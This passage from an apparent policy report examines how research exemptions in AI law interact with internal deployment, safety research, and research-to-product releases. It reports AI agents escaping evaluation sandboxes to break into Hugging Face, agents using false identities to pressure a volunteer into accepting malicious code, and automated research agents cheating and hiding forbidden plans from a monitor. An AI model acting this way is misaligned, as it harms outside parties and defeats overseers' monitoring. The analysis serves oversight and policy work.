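The remaining gap is that regulators may lack the facts they need to establish that a law applies, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model and what its staff do with the model. They often have no authority to demand these facts until they have established that the law applies. New York reduces this problem by requiring large developers to register, although the register does not show which models they use internally.

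Kwon and Casper examined the wording of laws and bills, some only months old, and did not study how companies behave under them. The gaps they found in these texts show what a developer could do without breaking a rule, but do not establish that any developer has arranged its work to exploit them. On the AI Act, they also rely heavily on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their agreement with him adds little independent support.

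### One model under four frameworks

Suppose Dacre, a large Californian company, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. For a year, it uses the model only to automate its own AI research. Staff in San Francisco, New York and Dublin work with the model, and nobody outside the company has access. Dacre describes the project as scientific research.

| Framework | Position during the year | Main uncertainty |
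|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably applies, because staff in Dublin use the system | Whether the research is a purely internal process that is not essential to a product |
| SB 53 | Dacre must manage risks from internal use but owes no public transparency report | When the use became extensive |
| RAISE | Much the same as in California, because Dacre operates the model partly in New York | When the use became extensive |
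| Risk Evaluation Act, if Congress passed it | Dacre would arguably have to take part in the programme but could not break the ban on deployment | Whether internal research counts as use in interstate or foreign commerce |

Dacre's model easily counts as general-purpose in the EU. Mayer Brown reports an indicative threshold of 10^23 operations, and Dacre used two thousand times that amount. Article 2(8) protected the training run but stopped applying when staff began to use the finished system. Article 2(6) would not apply either, because Dacre wants the research to improve a product. If the company closed its Dublin office and sent no results to Europe, it would have a much better argument than it can make from the word "scientific".

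In the United States, a research label would make almost no difference to Dacre. Neither the Californian duties on internal use nor the federal bill's definition of deployment depends on whether the company calls its work research. Dacre avoids publishing a transparency report in California because it has no outside users. It would have to publish one if it sold access to a single customer after the year ended, but by then the model would already have been used for a year to develop its successor. The laws therefore support the first step of the chain, building out of view, better than the second, using a research label to lower scrutiny.

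### Avoision and its opposite

Some scholars expect companies to make more use of the research label in Europe. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the term "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They suggest that, under the research exemption, a company could reorganise commercial work as research and keep the findings to itself. It could also use research posts to keep talented staff away from competitors, and start complying with the EU AI Act once it dominates the market. Or it could move work into a research unit, knowing that the unit's data and models tend to end up in products.

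This is a hypothesis about what companies might do. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that avoision under the Act is little documented so far, and they draw many of their examples from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. In American patent law, several defendants claimed an exemption for experimental use while pursuing activities that raised revenue, and lost.

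For the largest developers, the financial motive that Yew and colleagues describe is also weak. They cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model, whereas the Act's heaviest fines reach 7% of global revenue. Avoiding delay or disclosure might be worth more to such a company, but the company would still need an exemption that covers commercial research, and Pistillo interprets Article 2(6) as not covering it. Research moving into products is harder to rule out, because this can happen without any plan to avoid the law.

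By contrast, Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that the exemptions are too narrow for ordinary academic science. Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, and offering a free download may count as placing it on the market. For example, a university group that builds a system for grading exams, a use the Act treats as high-risk, can study it in its own laboratory without complying with the Act. But if the group posts the system online with its paper, as major AI conferences encourage, it may need to maintain a risk-management system and technical documentation for as long as the grading system exists. An open-source licence would not exempt the system, because the Act's open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems.

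One reply is that universities do not make their work available on the market, because the definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Commission guidance partly supports this, since it treats occasional supply by charities and hobbyists as non-commercial. Wernick and Meding prefer a broader definition that includes professional activity, because the Act also applies to public bodies and protects fundamental rights. They concede that regulators are unlikely to prioritise universities. Their more realistic concern is that cautious university lawyers will stop researchers from publishing. They report that the Commission's Omnibus proposal recognised the need for guidelines on both research exemptions, though mainly for the sake of medical AI.

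The two complaints conflict over publication. Yew and colleagues cite scholars who think anyone using the research exemption should have to share the results. If Wernick and Meding are right, a university that shares its system may lose the exemption, while a company that keeps an identical system secret is still exempt. Requiring researchers to publish their findings but not their models would avoid some of this conflict, but it would make the work harder for other scientists to check.

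### Japan's research whaling

Yew and colleagues mention Japan's whaling as another example of an exploited research exemption. The 1946 whaling convention allows governments to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used such permits to keep hunting in the Antarctic after an international moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits for Japan's JARPA II programme did not fall under the exemption.

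The judges tested whether JARPA II's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They did not try to find out what Japanese officials privately wanted. They accepted that the programme involved activities that could broadly count as science, and that a government can have several aims at once. The convention itself allows the sale of meat from whales killed for research.

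JARPA II failed this test. It aimed to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year, but Japan had not seriously examined whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. One stated objective was to study competition between whale species, yet in the first seven seasons the hunters killed only 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and Japan continued to rely on the same plan. The programme had no end date. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but the court found only two peer-reviewed papers, based on nine whales in total, and neither addressed the programme's objectives.

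A court could similarly ask whether a smaller model would have answered an AI project's research question, how the team decided on the amount of computing power, and whether the team stopped once it had its answer. OpenAI's study of small models with few connections would pass easily, because the models were built for their simplicity. Dacre's project would probably fail as science, since its results go into a product and nothing in the research plan limits how capable the model becomes. The AI Act is stricter than the whaling convention on one point, because Article 2(6) requires research to be the *sole* purpose. A commercial aim that the whaling judges could tolerate would therefore defeat the exemption.

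The test would be especially useful where nobody can prove a motive, but it requires evidence about the project. The judges in the whaling case had Japan's published research plan and its catch figures. A developer's plans and computing logs are usually private, so a regulator would first need the power to demand them. A project's size is also a poorer guide for AI than for whaling, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models. A safety team can therefore have a sound scientific reason to study a very large model, and few outsiders have the expertise to say how large it needs to be.

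Courts are also slow. The judgment on JARPA II came nine years after the program began in 2005, whereas a developer may release a model within months of first using it. A regulator that could apply the same test before a team trained its model would avoid much of this delay.

Even a clear ruling may not end the activity. Japan cancelled JARPA II, but in 2015 it started a redesigned research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. An AI developer that lost a similar case could write a better research plan for the same model, or drop the research claim and comply with the Act as a commercial provider.

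## Safety research as a reason to build dangerous capabilities

To pass the whaling judges' test, a developer would have to explain why its safety research needs such a capable model. Developers offer three explanations: some dangers appear only in the most capable models, evaluators can measure a danger only by getting the model to exhibit it, and AI systems will have to do much of the safety research themselves. Evidence supports all three, but acting on any of them can also make AI more capable.

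### The case for studying frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues for doing safety research on frontier models. Large models differ from small ones in ways that researchers cannot predict, so a result from a small model may not hold for a large one. The most serious problems, such as a model that successfully deceives people, may arise only in systems with close to human ability. Some safety methods also need capable models. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers while a person judges, which teaches researchers little if neither model can argue well. If future models do turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger. Rented access would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain a model and examine its internal workings.

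Anthropic acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated models. The company said it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. It had also trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. Its stated reason for later deploying Claude was that other developers had narrowed the gap between Claude and the best public models, not that it had reached a finding about safety.

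Under this argument, a developer has to keep building frontier models in order to study them. *The Checklist*, an essay on how an AI developer could succeed at safety, counts a shortage of compute, a failed training run and a missed technical breakthrough as threats to safety work. By that reasoning, almost any research that keeps a developer competitive also serves safety, so the safety rationale rules out almost none of it.

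Safety research is a better reason for access to frontier models than for building them. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models that companies have built, and developers let it switch off some of their safety filters. Other researchers could in principle retrain a model or examine its internals on a developer's secure computers, if the developer agreed. Anthropic replies that safety methods help only when someone builds them into real systems quickly, and that this takes an organisation with experience of both the methods and the systems.

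Whether safety research justifies building dangerous models depends largely on how hard safety turns out to be. If it is fairly easy, building frontier models to study them does little harm. If it is nearly impossible, each larger model adds danger. Anthropic itself warns that this second case might look like the first until very powerful systems exist, so researchers could be reassured by their experiments on frontier models until it was too late to stop.

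### Worst-case fine-tuning

Ordinary safety tests measure how a model behaves with its refusals in place, so they are a poor guide to the risks of an open-weight model, which anyone who downloads the weights can retrain. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to build the most dangerous version of it they could, much as gain-of-function researchers make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes this work. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

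The team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking exercises. They compared its performance with that of several open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

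In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of the team's four tests and did worse on the rest. On further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it roughly matched o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Retraining hardly improved its hacking. None of the models tested could complete a simulated network attack without hints, and the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company released gpt-oss.

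The "worst case" that Wallace and colleagues tested may not be the true worst case. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their software tools simple, so a future attacker might get more out of the model. But they used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few attackers have.

The study did little to advance capability, because the retrained model remained weaker overall than one OpenAI already offered. Doing the same with a frontier model would be more serious, because it could produce the most capable hacking system in existence, and the team's findings about improving performance would be just as useful for a commercial security product.

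The release decision also depended on what other companies had already released. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so the team judged the added risk small. They warn that a series of releases, each adding little, could together reach a dangerous level. The existing capability made the next release easier to justify in the company's own decision, though not in law.

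### Automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In July 2023, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, but dissolved the team less than a year later.

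The case for building dangerous capabilities for safety research is stronger now that models help build their successors. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the concern that alignment may fall behind if AI speeds up capability research while people still do alignment research by hand.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI could do some of this work. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small open-weight model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score was based on how much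 of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. It was averaged over three to five benchmarks, and was zero if any of them failed to improve.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. On deception they averaged 85%, while proposals from six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. This comparison favours the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents submitted more than 150 attempts and kept the best. Anthropic also reports that on deception Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

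Chen and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is weak evidence that AI could align a much stronger successor, because Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for the audit that produced the score and was almost as capable as the model it was training.

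The agents found safety methods, but the system that produced them has wider uses. If someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of mathematics or coding, it would search for ways to make models more capable. Anthropic has published the software so that others can build on it. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) treated the study as an early look at AI training AI. The software may add little for the largest developers, since they were already automating their research, but it could help smaller ones.

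Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because researchers get feedback on capability more easily. An automated researcher also needs supervision. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents retested the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating produced a method that the study reported as its best.

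### Does safety research raise capability?

The longest-running dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method, which later helped make ChatGPT a useful product.

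Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended the research in 2023. He argued that RLHF was the simplest plausible way to train a model to do what people want, and that researchers needed to get it working before they could study harder problems. He thought the research had sped up AI only slightly, because developers would soon have adopted something similar anyway. Critics replied that RLHF had helped make ChatGPT a success, which brought money and competitors into the field sooner. The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe.

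Anthropic sided with Christiano in *Core views*, noting that its later safety methods had built on RLHF. It also counted RLHF's commercial value as an advantage, because developers may invest more in safety if safer models are worth more to customers. If that is right, a profitable method can still be real safety research, and regulators can learn little from the label "safety" about how the work affects capability.

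In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurements. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on the main pattern in its results across benchmarks for subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −100% that they were reversed.

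| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
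| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A developer could therefore have raised its scores on the first four benchmarks just by training a larger model, and then presented the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing", whether or not it is intentional. They cite Google DeepMind, which reported one bias benchmark as a safety measure even though the benchmark's designers had included it only for comparison. The label was misleading, but this isn't evidence that the company meant to mislead.

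The correlations show that more capable models score better on some safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. On sycophancy, more capable models did worse and would have needed safety work of their own. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact numbers may not hold for current ones.

The 2026 automated-researcher experiment offers a more direct measurement because Chen and colleagues tested each model's capabilities before and after safety training. For the methods they reported, knowledge scores stayed level or rose in eight of ten cases, and mathematics scores did so in seven. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The safety gains were therefore not simply the result of capability gains. However, the capability check could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points, and it rejected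 methods only for lowering capability, not for raising it.

### Safety tests that reached outside systems

Three sets of incidents in 2026 showed that measuring dangerous capabilities can cause harm. The incidents at OpenAI began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of its models had solved. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July and explained that, to measure the models' full ability, staff had made them less likely to refuse and had left off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in public products. The models ran in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

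Agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July while looking for solutions to their tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also reached an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and four accounts on other services. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the incident was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers.

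OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. An internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff failed to recognise the warnings and pass them on, but nothing in the record shows that they hid them.

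The incident is good evidence that labeling work as testing can lower scrutiny. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most internal use of its coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on these evaluations. The test required turning off the filters, but OpenAI could have kept the monitors on, because monitoring a model need not make it less capable. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it may have improved those monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

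Anthropic's three breaches happened while its models lacked their usual monitoring, during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. The company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, and the Anadolu Agency reported that harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had found no warning of such serious misbehaviour in its audits before release. It has since added tests for this misbehaviour, including a hacking task that the model cannot solve within the rules.

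AISI detected its incident on 28 July. It had run hacking exercises 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent used false identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

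These figures imply that Mythos 5 broke the rules in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or about 3%. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI also cannot say to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real. Anthropic responded that AISI had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions" and had set no specific limits on their internet use, according to Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*.

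AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had allowed the access intentionally and has no product to sell, so neither an escape nor a commercial motive explains what happened. The incidents also support the case for frontier research, because the tests exposed behaviour that AISI had never seen and that Anthropic had missed in its audits.

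### Questions to ask of a safety rationale

An outsider who cannot establish a developer's motives can still ask four questions about a project:

- **Would anyone do the work without commercial gain?** It helps if a university, charity or government body has paid for something similar, or if the developer continues the project after cancelling the related product.
- **Does the developer contain the dangerous version and then delete it?** An inspector can check access logs, monitoring and a record of deletion.
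- **Does the developer share the results?** This should include unwelcome findings, but need not include instructions that an attacker could use.
- **Does the work advance safety more than capability?** Researchers can measure both before and after, as Chen and colleagues did.

The gpt-oss study does fairly well. OpenAI ran it to decide whether to release a model, so it had a commercial interest in the answer. But SecureBio, which had no model to sell, took part in the testing, so the question mattered to others too. Wallace and colleagues did not release the retrained weights, but they do not report deleting them. Deletion would have given only modest protection, because once OpenAI released the original model, a well-funded attacker could repeat the training. The team published detailed results and described its methods only in general terms.

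The study gave the public an estimate of how dangerous the model could become, and it did not produce anything clearly stronger than o3. The release that followed is harder to defend on safety and capability grounds, because it gave everyone permanent access to the model. A favorable judgment of a safety study therefore does not show that the product it supports is safe.

Safety researchers could reply that applying these questions strictly would block valuable work. A ban on commercially useful research would have excluded RLHF, on which later safety methods depend. Deleting every dangerous model would prevent other teams from checking results. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion; if it had deleted the model, investigators could not have run further experiments on it. Publishing results can help attackers. Researchers often cannot know in advance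 whether a project will do more for safety or for capability. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict even which benchmarks would track capability.

This reply is a persuasive argument against making the questions conditions for permission. A poor answer could instead lead to closer supervision, such as an outside monitor or a limit on the model's size. Containment is the exception, because a developer has to get it right before the work starts. AISI's exercises would have done well on the questions about commercial gain, sharing and capability, yet an agent still tried to deceive a stranger into accepting malicious code.

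## How research projects and research releases become products

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss ended in a release, and many other research projects also become products. A developer first gathers data, trains a model or attracts users on research terms, promising little about quality and perhaps leaving documentation for later. It then charges a fee, widens the licence or drops the word "experimental", while the data, weights and users stay the same. If the developer normally reviews products before launch but nobody reviews this system when its terms change, it reaches customers without the review it would have had if it had started as a product.

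### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes this to the risk that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. The company published a version about 8% as large, called its decision an experiment and said it might be wrong.

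OpenAI at first set no schedule for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, MIT Technology Review recounts, it switched to what it called a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time while outside partners studied the full model.

The partners' findings informed the last stage of the release, in November. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size and 6.07 for one about a quarter its size. OpenAI took the small increase over the half-size version as a reason to release the full model. But a group at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's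 text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

In this case research framing delayed the release and led to nine months of outside study, the opposite of the effect expected from the chain. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI showed similar caution. According to OpenAI, they built a comparable model, GROVER, and withheld its large versions.

Delaying the full release of GPT-2 could protect the public only until someone else published an equivalent model. OpenAI had acknowledged in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and larger models were already available by November. The company completed the process mainly to give other developers an example of a full staged release. It deliberately used the word "experiment" and publicly explained what it was doing.

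### ChatGPT's research preview

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) asked users to report problems and warned that the model sometimes made up plausible answers or complied with harmful requests. OpenAI also stated in an on-screen notice that the system was "not intended to give advice" and that company trainers might review conversations, according to a user's copy on the note-sharing site Scrapbox.

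Sixty-three days later, OpenAI started selling a $20-a-month subscription that offered faster responses and access at busy times (*Introducing ChatGPT Plus*, 2023). ITPro's *OpenAI launches $20 ChatGPT Plus in search of greater revenue* quotes the company as saying that millions of people had given feedback and that users found the system valuable for professional work such as drafting and programming. The volunteers who had improved the product by testing the preview were now potential customers.

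OpenAI staff do not seem to have planned for ChatGPT to become a mass-market product. A press account quoted by the programmer Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT had a million users within five days. "Low-key research preview" became a joke inside the company, and employees put it on laptop stickers. Willison (2025) quotes a *Forbes* report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn because employees were not impressed. It reversed the decision after more specialised alternatives failed to catch on internally and other companies' AI tools became popular. Competition may therefore have influenced the timing, but OpenAI is unlikely to have used the word "research" to get a mass-market product past regulators if its staff expected at most 100,000 users in the first week.

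The launch received little internal scrutiny. According to the account Willison quotes, some employees in safety roles did not realise it had happened. In May 2026 former director Helen Toner testified that OpenAI's board had learned of the launch from social media, the Daily Journal reports. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

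Both women were testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit. Zilis works for one of his companies and has four children with him. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, but that does not settle whether the directors' accounts are accurate. Toner also said she was used to the board not being informed about things. If so, the board might not have been told about a full product launch either, and the preview label is a weaker explanation for its not being told than it first seems.

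OpenAI has since used the word "preview" for a much more controlled release than ChatGPT's, which was open to anyone who signed up. In June 2026 Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners in a limited preview at the federal government's request. The Information reports that the government was to approve each customer during the preview. A regulator therefore learns little from the word unless it also knows who has access and who can deny it.

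### LLaMA's research licence

Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and said it would give the model only to approved researchers. These researchers received the weights themselves, so the approval process was the main safeguard. The full model appeared online within days. Copies circulated on the message board 4chan and the file-sharing network BitTorrent, according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

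Meta could not recall LLaMA after it leaked, whereas OpenAI could have shut down ChatGPT. The research licence restricted the people who had agreed to it but did little to control anyone who had downloaded a leaked copy. A review that assumed LLaMA would have a few thousand academic users would have been wrong within a week.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sent a letter of inquiry to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. Senator Hawley's office (2023) said that Meta's vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". The senators asked how Meta had assessed the risks, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its practices now that anyone could obtain the model. Next TV's *Meta Artificial Intelligence Leak Draws Bipartisan Hill Concern* reports that they also alleged that Meta had apparently failed to carry out any meaningful risk assessment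 before release.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but reaffirmed Meta's "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI". Experts told the outlet that the senators' letter threatened open-source AI. Scientists outside the largest companies do need a model's weights to study its internal workings. This is a good argument for giving weights to researchers, but it does not excuse weak vetting by a company that had promised to restrict access.

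Later that month, VentureBeat reported that Meta was working on a version for commercial use. In July the company released its next model, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it. By then developers around the world had spent months working with the leaked model. Nothing in the record suggests that Meta wanted the leak, and it would not have needed to restrict access if it had only wanted the model to spread. But Meta moved to a commercial licence deliberately, after the senators had raised their concerns.

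### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025. It promoted the model as its most capable yet but did not publish a model card (also called a system card). Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

The card appeared almost a month after the model, according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. On 28 April Google added that outside testers had taken part, but didn't name them. PauseAI considers that the late report violated the spirit of the summit commitments, and that Google explicitly violated them by not saying whether governments had been involved in testing.

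In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, asking Google to set a timeline for publishing safety evaluations of future models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by AISI. But the company also said that AISI had received the model only after its public release. AISI's tests therefore could not have influenced the decision to release the model publicly, though they could have led to later fixes.

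Google could have published a short safety report when it launched the experimental model and revised it later. People can misuse an experimental model from its first day, and Google already had enough test results to advertise the model's lead on benchmarks. There is a reasonable case for documenting only a finished model, because an experimental version may change every few weeks and an outdated model card can mislead readers.

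Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the claim about labels better than ChatGPT does. Google was an experienced developer that usually published model cards, and it was promoting this model rather than launching it quietly, so it almost certainly expected people to use it. Google chose both the label and the date of the model card, so the delay was within its control. The reason for the delay is less certain, since the safety team may have finished late.

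California's SB 53 would now make such a delay harder, because a developer cannot postpone the transparency report by calling a release experimental. The law's exception for evaluation is unlikely to cover a model that its developer advertises to the general public.

### LAION's dataset

Data can also pass from research to commerce, and the organisation that collects it is often not the one that profits. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the German non-profit LAION created a public dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that developers can use to train generative AI. The makers of the commercial image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of LAION's data.

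Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION for copying one of his pictures from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading, as Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains. LAION relied on exceptions in copyright law for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large collections of works. German law has two exceptions of this kind, both based on an EU directive:

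- **Scientific research.** Non-commercial research organisations can copy works they have lawful access to, even if the owner objects.
- **General use.** Anyone, including a company, can copy such works unless the owner has objected in a form that machines can read.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024. The Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal on 10 December 2025 and held that LAION could use the scientific exception, according to the case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. According to the law firm Freshfields, the judges found that the general exception also applied, because the agency's objection was not machine-readable. They allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, where the case was still pending in July 2026.

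The research label made no difference in this case, because a company that copied the same picture could have relied on the general exception. The label would have mattered if the agency had put its objection into code that a scraping program recognises, because LAION could still have copied the picture but a company could not have.

A company cannot fully avoid such an objection by using LAION's dataset, because the dataset consists of links and descriptions rather than the pictures themselves. The company has to download each picture and needs its own legal basis for doing so. The research project saves it the work of finding billions of pictures and checking that each one matches its description. IPWatchdog's *German Court Says Non-Commercial AI Training Data Meets Scientific Research Exception* (2024) points out that the case was about copying a picture to build the dataset, not about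 training a model on it. LAION's victory therefore leaves open whether the dataset's commercial users complied with the law.

### Companies without a product

Some companies pursue advanced AI without releasing anything along the way. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with two colleagues in June 2024. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, they promised a single product, a safe superintelligence, with no interim releases. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that SSI gave no public demonstration in its first two years, yet investors valued it at about $32 billion. In 2025 The Decoder saw a similar trend at Thinking Machines Lab, another young AI company.

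In July 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would give it access to enough new hardware to increase its computing power tenfold. Nvidia did not disclose the sum, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion. Nvidia decided to invest after receiving unusual access to SSI's "closely guarded" research, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*.

SSI has announced its goal openly, and nothing in the record shows that it has misled anyone, so its development work is undisclosed rather than covert. Having no product may even make the company safer, because it can stop a project that looks dangerous without missing a launch date or losing customers to a rival.

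Duties that depend on release would not apply to SSI while it keeps its models to itself. It can probably afford a training run large enough to make it a frontier developer under California law, since the reported $5 billion is about four times Epoch AI's highest estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. With such a run, SSI would have to report critical safety incidents but would not have to publish a transparency report.

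California's requirement to publish a safety framework covers internal use, but it probably wouldn't apply to SSI either, because a company with nothing to sell is unlikely to reach the $500 million revenue threshold. The threshold exempts well-funded firms with no customers as well as small firms. Legislators could close this gap by counting spending on compute as well as revenue.

SSI opened with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, so the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act would probably not apply to its internal research unless it had some connection to the EU or New York. The federal evaluation programme that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed could include SSI, but Congress has not passed their bill. If SSI keeps to its plan, its superintelligence will be the first model for which California requires it to publish a transparency report.

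## Concealed programmes in nuclear, biological and industrial history

The AI companies described so far have kept quiet, published late or used a convenient label, but nothing in the record proves that any of them hid a capability from people entitled to know about it. Historians, prosecutors and defectors have documented five secret projects in other fields where people did, in enough detail to show how they hid the work, how long the secrecy lasted and what happened afterwards.

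### Israel's reactor at Dimona

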